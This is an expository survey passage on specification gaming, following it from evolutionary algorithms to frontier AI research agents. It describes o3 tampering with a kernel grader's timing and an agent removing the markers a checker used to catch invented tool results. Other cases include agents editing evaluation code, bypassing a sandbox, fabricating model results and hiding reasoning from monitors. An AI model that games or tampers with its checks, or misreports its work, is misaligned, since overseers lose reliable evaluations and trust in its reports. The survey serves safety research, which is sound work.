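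Changing a fitness function to close one loophole can create another. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved, so he instead scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the block that had started lowest high into the air.

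GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs, mutates their code and favours versions that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. Neither Lehman and colleagues nor Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, records how anyone noticed. Weimer's *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013) adds the case of a small web server with a security hole in the feature that accepts data from visitors. None of the server's five tests covered that feature, and GenProg removed the feature. It produced a good repair after a sixth test was added.

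In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer file. With the file missing, the comparison code gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

Charles Ofria's case looks the most like deceit. He studies evolution with small programs that copy themselves. His system needs no explicit fitness function because the fastest copiers take over. For one experiment, he wanted to hold copying speed constant. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, ran the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. He had been giving the test environment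 the same inputs every time, and the surviving programs did not copy themselves when they received those inputs but copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

None of these programs had a model of Ofria or his test. He deleted mutants that were fast both inside and outside the test, so mutants that were fast only outside it no longer had to compete with them. The filter therefore selected for behaving differently under test. When Ofria randomized the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that increased their speed. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing as slow. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed in the main population and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

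Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip, using a fitness function that rewarded circuits for telling a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly. Thompson then switched off the parts that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no change, but performance dropped, apparently because the working parts relied on subtle electromagnetic effects from the rest. The circuit also depended on the temperature of the lab and on manufacturing quirks of that chip. Thompson had in effect tested candidates on one chip in one room, so nothing in the score favoured a design that would work elsewhere.

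In another case from the collection, researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, and the organisms turned mutation off. Most mutations do harm, so a lineage that stops mutating beats its rivals in the short run, but it can no longer improve. Lehman and colleagues note that the effect disappears when the search is not forced to favour short-term gains. Of the older cases, this one comes closest to a self-improvement loop that damages its own proposer, because the mutation rate controlled how new candidates arose.

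### When a language model writes the mutations

In newer systems, a language model takes the place of random mutation. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used this method to evolve programs that decide which entries to discard from a language model's KV cache. The cache stores numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt so that the model need not process the prompt again. For long prompts, it can take up as much memory as the model itself. The programs' score was the model's accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of tasks on long texts, and in the final evaluation each program was supposed to keep only 12 percent of the cache.

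Programs from two of four runs scored 95.6, while the model scored 95.7 with its whole cache. The small loss made the researchers suspicious, and when they checked which tokens the programs kept, they found that the programs kept all of them. A mutation had deleted five characters that cut a ranked list down to its top entries, and the evaluator never checked the list's length. Once the researchers restored the cut, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 69.2 for ChunkKV, an existing method.

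The two programs scored the same while they kept the whole cache, although one was nearly as good as an existing method and the other was close to useless. Once a program keeps the whole cache, its ranking of tokens no longer affects the score, so later mutations can ruin the ranking without lowering the score.

A longer run found a good program and then lost it in the same way. By round 1,073, its best program discarded 83 percent of the cache and scored about 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the researchers' own best policy. By round 1,264, a program that kept the whole cache and scored 95.6 had replaced it. The missing discard step was in code that the researchers had marked as off-limits, but the search software did not enforce the marking.

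Any programmer could drop five characters by mistake, and nothing suggests that it was a deliberate attempt to cheat. It was also a much smaller change than a real improvement would have been. The best policy ranked tokens by a combination of three signals, and none of the four shorter runs (500 rounds each) found a program that used it.

The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write faster GPU kernels, and Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Within days, outsiders ran some of the kernels, and one user measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. The company apologized, tightened the evaluation and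 began revising its results.

### A mutator that can read

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, does not let candidates edit the evaluation function. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, the language AlphaEvolve works in, a program can define its own type of list and set the length that other code receives for it. If a grader used the length of a candidate's list to count the points in a geometric construction, a list of three points could be counted as a thousand. Protecting the grader's code doesn't prevent this if the grader relies on the candidate's code for a count it should make itself.

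Random mutation would almost never produce this trick, because it takes several edits that fit together and none of them raises the score alone. A language model can write all of them at once, because it was trained on a great deal of Python and has some ability to predict what a grader will check. Bäuerle and colleagues attribute the ingenuity of AlphaEvolve's exploits to its use of language models, and call such exploits a frequent failure. A second model checked the set-up for known weaknesses before each experiment, but new exploits still appeared during the runs.

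A model that can open the grader's files and run them has a further advantage. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compares two search systems on the problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. OpenEvolve generates each program from a single model reply. Vesper, the paper's own system, uses agents that read files, run the evaluation and debug their work before submitting it.

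Impossible scores are easy to spot in this puzzle. The circles cannot cover more area than the square has, so

$$\left(\sum r_i\right)^2 \le 26\sum r_i^2 \le \frac{26}{\pi},$$

which limits the sum of the radii to about 2.88. The table shows two runs of each system without any screening for exploits.

| System | Model | Programs per run | Highest score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.2-codex | 1,510 | 2.541 | 2.541 |
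| Vesper | GPT-5.1-codex-mini | 110 | 2.636 | 2.636 |
| Vesper | GPT-5.2-codex | 452 | above 10 billion | 2.636 |

GPT-5.2-codex never exceeded the limit when it could return only a single reply, but as an agent it reached scores in the billions. The two setups differ in more than access to the grader, so that access may not fully explain the gap. The agent also found much better valid packings, so an engineer who withholds access to the grader to prevent exploits may also lose real progress.

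In further runs, a second agent reviewed every candidate program. It flagged 8 to 17 percent of the larger model's programs as exploits, depending on the configuration, and none of the smaller model's. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit the evaluation more often, but two models on one puzzle are weak evidence for a trend. The reviewer was also the smaller model, so it might have missed exploits in its own programs, although none of that model's unscreened scores exceeded the limit either.

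### How one inflated candidate takes over

A population offers some protection, because the search does not depend on a single current best candidate. But high scorers have more offspring, and offspring tend to inherit whatever made the parent score well.

Suppose one creature in Sims's set-up finds a trick that lets it score ten times as high as each of the other 59 survivors, roughly the advantage that Krcah's toppling poles had. It produces 10/69 of the 240 offspring, or about 35. If all of them inherit the trick, 36 of the next 60 survivors have it, and they produce 94 percent of the next 240 offspring. After two generations, 87 percent of the population uses the trick. In practice, it would spread more slowly because some mutations would break it.

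Some systems choose parents by rank, so a slightly inflated score can do as much harm as an enormous one. Vesper divides its programs among five "islands" of at most five programs each to preserve different approaches. About 70% of the time, it picks a parent from the top fifth of an island, which is a single program. After every 50 new programs, it copies the highest-scoring programs to neighbouring islands, so an exploit can reach all five islands within about 100 programs.

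The inflated score then keeps programs that do the task from replacing the incumbent. In the KV-cache search, a program that really discarded most of the cache would have had to match the accuracy of the full cache to win. Hu and Tang described the same lock-in for incumbents that scored well by luck, but this case is worse because new test questions would not lower the score. Deleting the answer file caused a different problem, because every program then got full marks and the search could no longer use the score to distinguish good parents from bad ones.

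Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single exploit can make the rest of a search meaningless, but their own results are milder. With the larger model, the best valid packing scored 2.63599 in the unscreened runs and either 2.63599 or 2.63110 in the screened ones. Vesper picks lower-scoring parents 30% of the time, which may have preserved some lineages without exploits, or the search may have found its best valid packing before the exploits spread. Either way, the valid result was useful only because the researchers knew which scores to discard.

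### How common are such failures?

These stories cannot show how often a search goes wrong. Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask for anecdotes, received 90 submissions, and published a selection they call "greatest hits". They believe that a mismatch between the fitness function and the goal is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, but they leave it to future work to survey how often surprises occur.

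Selection can also hide exploits, because people notice dramatic ones, such as a creature that falls over or a score of ten billion, and can miss the rest. Thompson found his circuit's oddities only because he took a working circuit apart, and a less curious engineer would have recorded a success. A collection of noticed cases therefore overstates how dramatic exploits usually are and may understate how many there are.

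Program repair offers something closer to a base rate for these failures. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. Because of errors in the evaluation code, most of the patches failed even the tests that were supposed to have validated them. The overwhelming majority were incorrect, although the systems' developers had reported them as results. The finding may not carry over to tasks with stronger tests. According to Weimer, a repair is only as good as the technique or the test suite, whichever is worse.

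In most of the collected cases, someone noticed and fixed the exploit, and the search then did the task. Sims's creatures, for example, evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. But fixing exploits took patience. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next run broke another physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

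### The case for inventiveness

Lehman and colleagues told these stories largely to show that evolution is creative, by which they mean that it produces things both original and effective. Many of their examples don't involve loopholes. Antoine Cully's team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot, searching for the fastest gait for each combination of how often the feet touched the ground. In one combination, no foot ever touched the ground. The team assumed this was impossible, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

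Some exploits were useful. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The winning programs applied a force so large that its value overflowed in the simulator and came out as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. They would have been disastrous on a real ship, but they exposed a fault in the simulator, and Feldt later proposed using evolutionary search to find bugs. AlphaEvolve's users kept having to close loopholes in their experiments, but the same experiments also led to several published papers of new mathematics.

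Lehman and colleagues place Thompson's circuit among the legitimate solutions. It is an excellent design for someone who needs one detector on one chip in one room, but a failure for someone who plans to manufacture thousands. Whether a find counts as an exploit depends on requirements that the fitness function leaves out and that more searching can't supply. A gate that rejected everything unexpected would have discarded the elbow-walking robot along with the toppling poles. Krcah and Cully's team each had a score that looked too good, and they found out why by watching the creature move.

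## Self-modifying programs that raised their own scores

A program that rewrites itself can change the code that will write its next revision, and sometimes the records that determine its score, whereas Krcah's toppling creatures could not change the search that evolved them. Researchers have published only a few cases of such programs gaming their own scores, and the oldest dates from the early 1980s.

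### A rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

EURISKO used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to explore subjects such as set theory, circuit design and war games. Lenat stored the heuristics in the same form as the program's other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another or create a new one. Each had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000, which the program raised or lowered according to how useful the heuristic had been. Other things being equal, the program preferred heuristics with a higher Worth. Lenat pruned the heuristics only about once every 12 hours of running time, and in between the program relied on its own ratings.

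Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* reports that one of the first heuristics the EURISKO program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not see at first what made it so good, so they watched it run and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The journalist George Johnson (1984) tells nearly the same story in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. He writes that the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and entered its own name as their creator, but did nothing useful. Johnson had interviewed Lenat, so his article is not independent confirmation, but the two accounts agree that the rule raised its own score by taking credit for work it had not done. Neither account includes a measure of how much this harmed the program's discoveries.

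The heuristics could change any part of EURISKO, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent. He finally set aside a small core of code that the heuristics could not modify. Nothing suggests that H59 arose from a plan. In a program that keeps generating rules, a rule that collects credit will score well however it arose. Another heuristic called for deleting every heuristic the program had created, but EURISKO deleted that one among the first, which ended the problem.

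EURISKO's best-known success also came from loopholes. In 1981 it tested designs in simulated battles to create a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game with more than 100 pages of rules. Under those rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore put 101 people on ships that needed 99, so that the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, won the tournament, although Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit.

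Lenat acknowledged that few of these findings applied to real naval design. But he wanted to win the tournament, which used the same rules as the simulation, so success in simulated battles was very close to his goal. Worth was only a stand-in for usefulness, so H59 could score high on it without being useful.

### An accuracy of more than 1,000 percent

Forty years later, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write the revisions in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Their loop runs a short program called an improver, which prompts the model for better versions of another program and returns the one with the highest score. STOP also runs the improver on its own code, and scores each new improver by how well the programs it produces perform.

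In the main test, those programs had to learn a hidden rule from labeled strings of bits, some of them mislabeled. The grader counted the correct predictions and divided by the number of test cases. One revision returned its predictions in an array with an unexpected shape, and the grader reported an accuracy of more than 1,000 percent. This can happen when the predictions form a column and the answers form a row, because the numerical library then compares every prediction with every answer. With 100 test cases, random guesses would agree with the answers in about half of the 10,000 pairs, and dividing those 5,000 matches by 100 gives an accuracy of 5,000 percent.

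Zelikman and colleagues also found a problem that was harder to catch because it produced no impossible scores. When they did not strictly enforce the limits on how often a program could call the language model or the grader, most programs stayed within them at first. Programs that exceeded the limits did better on the task, so the loop tended to select them.

The loop could also damage itself without exploiting anything. Across five runs with GPT-4, the improvers' average results on unseen problems rose over the first few rounds. Across 25 runs with the weaker GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only 12 percent of the runs gained at least 3 percent. Some of GPT-3.5's ideas, such as replacing text at random in a small share of lines, left a short test program intact but broke the longer improver. If each line has a 2 percent chance of damage, a 10-line program has an 82 percent chance of staying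 intact, but a 60-line improver has only a 30 percent chance. Since the score came from the test programs, a change could look harmless and still break the improver that had to write the next change.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine revises itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive protects against such damage. A run starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. When the system picks a parent from the archive, an agent's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working offspring it already has.

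The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, describes one feature that might help, and edits its own code to create a child with that feature. The child first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from Python projects, the strongest agents attempt another 140. The agents cannot change the code that maintains the archive and selects the parents.

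Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, its score rose 24 points (from 14 to 38 percent) on the 50 tasks that guided the search and 16.5 points (from 14.2 to 30.7 percent) on the full benchmark. The score on the search tasks therefore overstated the gain by at least 7.5 points, but about two thirds of the gain carried over to the full benchmark, and the improvements also helped with other models and benchmarks.

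Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without the archive, always revising the latest version that could still edit code. One poor change then made later improvements harder. In the run with the archive, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A rule that kept only versions scoring higher than their parents would have discarded both.

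### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

The team used the same system to try to fix a fault in the agents. When the conversation history grew long, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log it reported that six database tests had passed, although it had run none. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, the invented result then became part of the agent's context, and the agent went on as if its changes had passed the tests.

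To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code write special markers into the log at every real tool call. A checking function then searched the model's own text for those markers, since their presence there meant the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding detected imitations. If there were none, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. An agent's score was its average over three SWE-bench tasks, so the maximum was 2. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents. The agents could still edit the code that wrote the markers, but they had instructions not to change the markers.

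The run lasted 150 iterations. One agent, node 114, reached a score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. Its code no longer wrote the markers and instead recorded the same tool calls in a different layout, with the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". The checker needed the markers to detect invented results, so it found none, although the model was still inventing them.

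The edit looks like routine tidying, and the agent could not see the function it disabled, so the log alone does not prove that it intended to cheat. However, the researchers found that such hacking was more frequent when they left the checking functions visible. They give no rates, but the difference suggests adversarial drift. Instructing the agent to leave the markers alone was not enough. Zelikman and colleagues saw something similar with a setting that confined generated code to a sandbox, a restricted environment. In 10,000 improvement attempts, GPT-4 apparently bypassed the sandbox 0.42 percent of the time, often with a comment about efficiency. Adding a warning made no significant difference.

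Node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, and the researchers say it did not hack the objective. Its ancestors first improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. Deleting these calls helps a coding agent because later steps no longer build on false results, but it probably also removes the text that the checker searches. The score therefore does not show whether the model itself invented results less often.

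With only three tasks, an agent that sometimes invents results could also go undetected by chance. If an agent invented results on half of all tasks, independently, it would have a one in eight chance of inventing none on the three tested, and about 19 of 150 such agents would wrongly appear to have stopped. Zhang and colleagues chose three because they expected an agent that invented results on one task to do so on the others, which would make this kind of error less likely.

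The archive kept both agents, so the false score did not eliminate node 96, as it could have in a loop that keeps only one agent. But the score made node 114 more likely to be chosen as a parent, at least until that agent had more offspring. Anyone who chose the winner by score alone would have picked the agent that solved nothing. According to Sakana AI, the researchers caught the hack because the system records every change, which let them read the edit. Zhang and colleagues have released their code and the model's logs, so others can look for cases they missed.

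### Gains that disappear on unfamiliar bugs

In *Harmony Harness*, another team (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) later ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on secure programming, where an agent's code must pass functional tests and withstand a known attack. They compared it with their own method and with Meta-Harness, an earlier method that rewrites a harness as a single block. They let each method search on one set of tasks, then tested the resulting harness on tasks of an unfamiliar kind. On SecRepoBench, for example, these involved types of crash that had not come up in the search. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the share of tasks on which the code withstood the attack.

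| Method and what it optimized | SecRepoBench, search tasks | SecRepoBench, unfamiliar tasks | BaxBench, search tasks | BaxBench, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, function only | 3.3 | −3.4 | 3.6 | −7.1 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | 13.3 | 3.3 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Meta-Harness, both | 16.6 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, both | 20.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Harmony Harness, both | 36.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 10.7 |

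Each set had only 30 tasks on SecRepoBench and 28 on BaxBench, so one task is worth more than 3 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained six tasks in its SecRepoBench search and none on the unfamiliar bugs. When Meta-Harness optimized function alone, security on the unfamiliar tasks fell by one task on SecRepoBench and two on BaxBench, which may be noise. Yu and colleagues describe the figures as averages over three runs, but every figure corresponds to a whole number of tasks. Averages over three runs would often include a fraction of a task, so the results may rest on less data than described.

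The gain was missing on SecRepoBench because several descendants of the Darwin Gödel Machine had hard-coded assumptions about the search tasks' bugs. One treated every task as a program that read past the end of its memory while decoding text. Another worked through a fixed list of repairs for programs that wrote past the end of their memory. These assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks for the descendants to pass selection, but they were useless against other kinds of bug.

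This does not contradict the original results, in which gains carried over to other benchmarks. Yu and colleagues used a different language model and narrower tasks, and combined function and security into one score. They also had their own method to promote, Harmony Harness, which has a step for finding task-specific rules and making them general. They found no such hardcoding in it, but it kept only about half of its security gain on unfamiliar tasks.

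### Full marks for insecure code

The result was more extreme in a variant of Harmony Harness where the proposer could read the grader's raw error messages and the gate accepted any child that passed at least as many functional tests as before. The winning harness scored 100 percent on both function and security across the 30 search tasks. The starting harness had achieved both on 46.7 percent of them.

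Yu and colleagues found from the harness's logs that the code it wrote was not secure. The harness could not reach the grading files, so the score came from an intact grader. A test with a known attack can miss such a failure, since a program can block that attack and still contain the weakness that made it possible. The researchers blame the acceptance rule because it relied on the same tasks the proposer was trying to pass. But the variant changed both the rule and the feedback, so the result cannot establish which mattered more.

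The team also deliberately ran a test without the barriers that normally keep an agent away from the grading files. The agent altered the evaluation program, and its reported scores were then 100 percent on every measure.

### Three ways to raise a score

These cases involve three kinds of exploit, which differ in what a new set of tasks would reveal. One is memorizing the tasks, as the harnesses with built-in bug types did. The system's score then falls on other kinds of task, even with the same grader. In the SecRepoBench comparison, however, true performance on unfamiliar bugs stalled but did not measurably fall. On BaxBench, the Darwin Gödel Machine solved one more unfamiliar task. The evidence comes from two small benchmarks, with at most three runs on each.

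A system can also produce what the grader checks for without the quality the grader is meant to detect. The harness that wrote insecure code did this, and so did the STOP revision with the misshapen array. New tasks may not expose such an exploit if the grader stays the same, since an array that breaks the accuracy formula would break it on any set of bit strings. Yu and colleagues describe one such harness but do not say how many of its programs were insecure, so it is unclear whether its security stalled or fell below the starting level. The STOP case is a single incident, and the researchers do not report the revision's true accuracy.

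A program can change the measurement by altering the grader or the records the grader reads. The agent with access to the grading files rewrote the grader. H59 and node 114 left the grading code alone and changed the records, H59 by adding false credits and node 114 by removing the markers. Node 114 would have received another perfect score on new tasks.

Node 114's true performance appears to have stalled, since the model kept inventing results, but nobody counted how often it did so before and after the edit. H59 gained its Worth without contributing anything, and Lenat had no separate measure of the program's ability that might have shown a decline. The run with the altered grader provides no information about ability. The evidence for this kind of exploit is therefore one heuristic, one agent from a single 150-iteration run, and one deliberate test.

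Changing the measurement can also do the most harm to the rest of a run, because a loop can't rank its candidates once its grader is disabled. This happened in the GenProg run that lost its answer file. When a harness has only memorized some tasks, one that solves more tasks can still outscore it.

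## Score gaming by frontier models that do AI research

A laboratory that uses its own models to do research is a self-improvement loop with people in it. The models write and run experiments, the results serve as the proxy score, and the researchers who decide what goes into the next model are the gate. If an agent fakes a speedup or trains a model on the test answers, the laboratory may adopt a method that does not work. This risk depends partly on how often agents game their scores.

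### OpenAI's o3 on research tasks

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems such as making a training script run faster. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of HCAST runs but in every run of one RE-Bench task. When asked to write a fast GPU kernel, o3 wrote a program that found the answer the grader had already computed and interfered with the timing.

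o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its RE-Bench runs, more than 43 times the rate on HCAST. RE-Bench agents could see the whole scoring function, which METR suggested made it easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

Even a cheating rate of 0.7 percent would matter in a search, because successful cheats tend to get the highest scores. If every cheating run outscores every honest one, the highest-scoring of 100 runs is a cheating run about half the time.

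METR looked for suspicious runs in two ways. On RE-Bench, its staff read the runs with abnormally high scores, then read every other run of the same tasks, which turned up many failed attempts to cheat. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so METR had another model flag suspicious transcripts for people to review. Together, the two methods found five cases in runs by an older Claude model. Both methods caught two, only the model caught another two, and only the high-score check caught the fifth. METR concluded that it might be missing a good deal of cheating.

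Misunderstanding does not explain all of this, because when METR asked o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. Instructions also made little difference on one task that METR tested with 20 attempts per wording. o3 planned a hack in 80 percent of attempts with the original prompt, 80 percent when asked not to cheat, and 95 percent when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended (reprinted in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey published by MIRI; Rogero, 2026). A threat worked better in a one-week replication published by BlueDot, where o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs at first but in only 3 of 10 after a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification. The person who ran the replication could not say what general lesson to draw from this.

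### When cheating swamps the measurement

By June 2026, cheating could make a capability test unusable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. For example, Sol used some of its interim submissions to expose hidden tests.

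METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Other benchmarks suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, which makes the largest figure hard to believe. A laboratory that ranked its models by this test without checking for cheating would have given Sol that largest figure, which is more than 20 times the smallest.

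Rogero also cites high rates from other evaluators. According to his survey, METR's Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026 found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. It tried various elaborate ways to extract the grading criteria from the test software. In June, the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successful solutions, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

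An agent working on an unsolved research problem has no published fix to retrieve, so Cursor's figure may have little bearing on research, though the agent could still make up its results.

### Shortcuts when an honest route exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts on tasks they could also do honestly. The four kinds of task were building a data pipeline that ends in a trained model, tracing faults through server logs, speeding up code, and reconstructing missing records. The models worked on single steps or on chains of up to seven, in which later steps needed the output of earlier ones.

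A grader outside the agents' sandbox recomputed the answers. Fixed rules then searched the log of commands and file accesses for six types of exploit, such as altering the evaluation or skipping required work. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. He found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero faked its results on a machine learning task, an exploit that would be especially harmful in a laboratory. The task's checker looked only for a model file and a report with three performance figures. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible figures and submitted an empty model file.

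The table gives the percentage of runs with an exploit for seven of the models. The harder versions offer the same shortcuts but take about twice as much work to complete honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
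| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The rate rose on the harder versions for all 13 models. The two DeepSeek models shared an architecture and initial training data, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on worked examples. The gap between them suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although the later training may have differed in other ways.

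Thaman also reports that exploits become more common in longer chains, with a jump at five steps. He attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first one that agents cannot check themselves. The evidence is thin because each model attempted only five chains of each length. The average rate of 8.1 percent at length five is about five exploited chains across all models. A longer chain also gives an agent more chances to cheat, so the exploit rate would rise with length even if the risk at each step stayed the same.

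Tighter controls, such as less file access and stricter output checks, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and task success hardly changed.

### Agents that can edit the evaluation code

In many machine learning projects, the code that computes the score sits in the same folder as the code an agent is editing. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents in this situation by having them improve the training of three small models, which predicted credit risk, labelled images and judged the sentiment of sentences. The agents could cheat by changing the evaluation code or by letting the training program read the test data. The researchers recorded every edit and file access, and compared the reported score with one from an untouched copy of the evaluation code.

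The agents tampered with the evaluation code in half of their runs without being told to, but they never read the test data during training. Scoring with a protected copy of the code made the tampering ineffective, although the median run took 25 to 31 percent longer. Scripted attacks showed that this protection does not block access to the test data during training, so the test data needs a separate barrier.

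The 50 percent figure is a poor guide to frontier models because the agents ran on TinyLlama and Qwen, which are much weaker. It also may not describe either of the two agent designs. Each design accounted for half of the runs, and the rate was exactly 50 percent with both models, so one design may have edited the evaluation code every time and the other never.

### Do newer models cheat less?

Developers' own tests mostly show improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Their safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), puts the model's rate of successful cheating in training environments at or near the lowest of any recent model. An online summary of an earlier Anthropic report, *Reward Hacking*, states that Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0 percent of coding problems that had no honest solution, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview hacked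 37.5 percent. When told not to hack, they hacked 37.5 and 20.0 percent, respectively.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the largest drop in score gaming. For some of the hardest problems in a cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer in the test equipment, where it was easier to reach but off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4 percent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate test, Sol misreported its coding work about four times as often as Astra, which matters for a laboratory that relies on its agents' summaries.

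Other comparisons found the opposite. In Thaman's tests, o3 had a higher exploit rate than the older o1. Snorkel AI (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 showed awareness of being in a benchmark in 49.0 percent of trials, versus 16.7 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Agents that showed this awareness tended to look for leaked solutions. Rogero considers the evidence mixed. Cursor found that more capable models hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. A benchmark of impossible coding tasks found the same pattern, except among Claude models. SpecBench, by contrast, found smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores for stronger models.

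Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks. A more capable model can solve more of a fixed set of tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat on them. But people also give newer models harder work, and Thaman's results suggest that cheating returns when honest solutions become difficult. The sources agree more about longer tasks. Hacking rose with chain length in Thaman's tests, with program size in SpecBench, and with search steps on the kernel tasks, though length may not be the only cause.

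A low measured rate is also less reassuring if a model can hide what it does. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at completing side tasks undetected. METR had warned in its report on Sol that if future models showed much less misbehaviour, they might simply have learned to evade detection.

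### From a gamed result to the next model

These studies measure how often the agents that do the loop's work game their scores. Score gaming harms the loop only if a gamed result gets past the people and tests that check it.

Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so it can make a model keep using a hack. Anthropic reports that some environments it used to train Mythos 5.1 to operate computers accidentally rewarded guessing login details. Related hacks then appeared in environments kept out of training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs. Rogero also cites earlier Anthropic work in which models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research.

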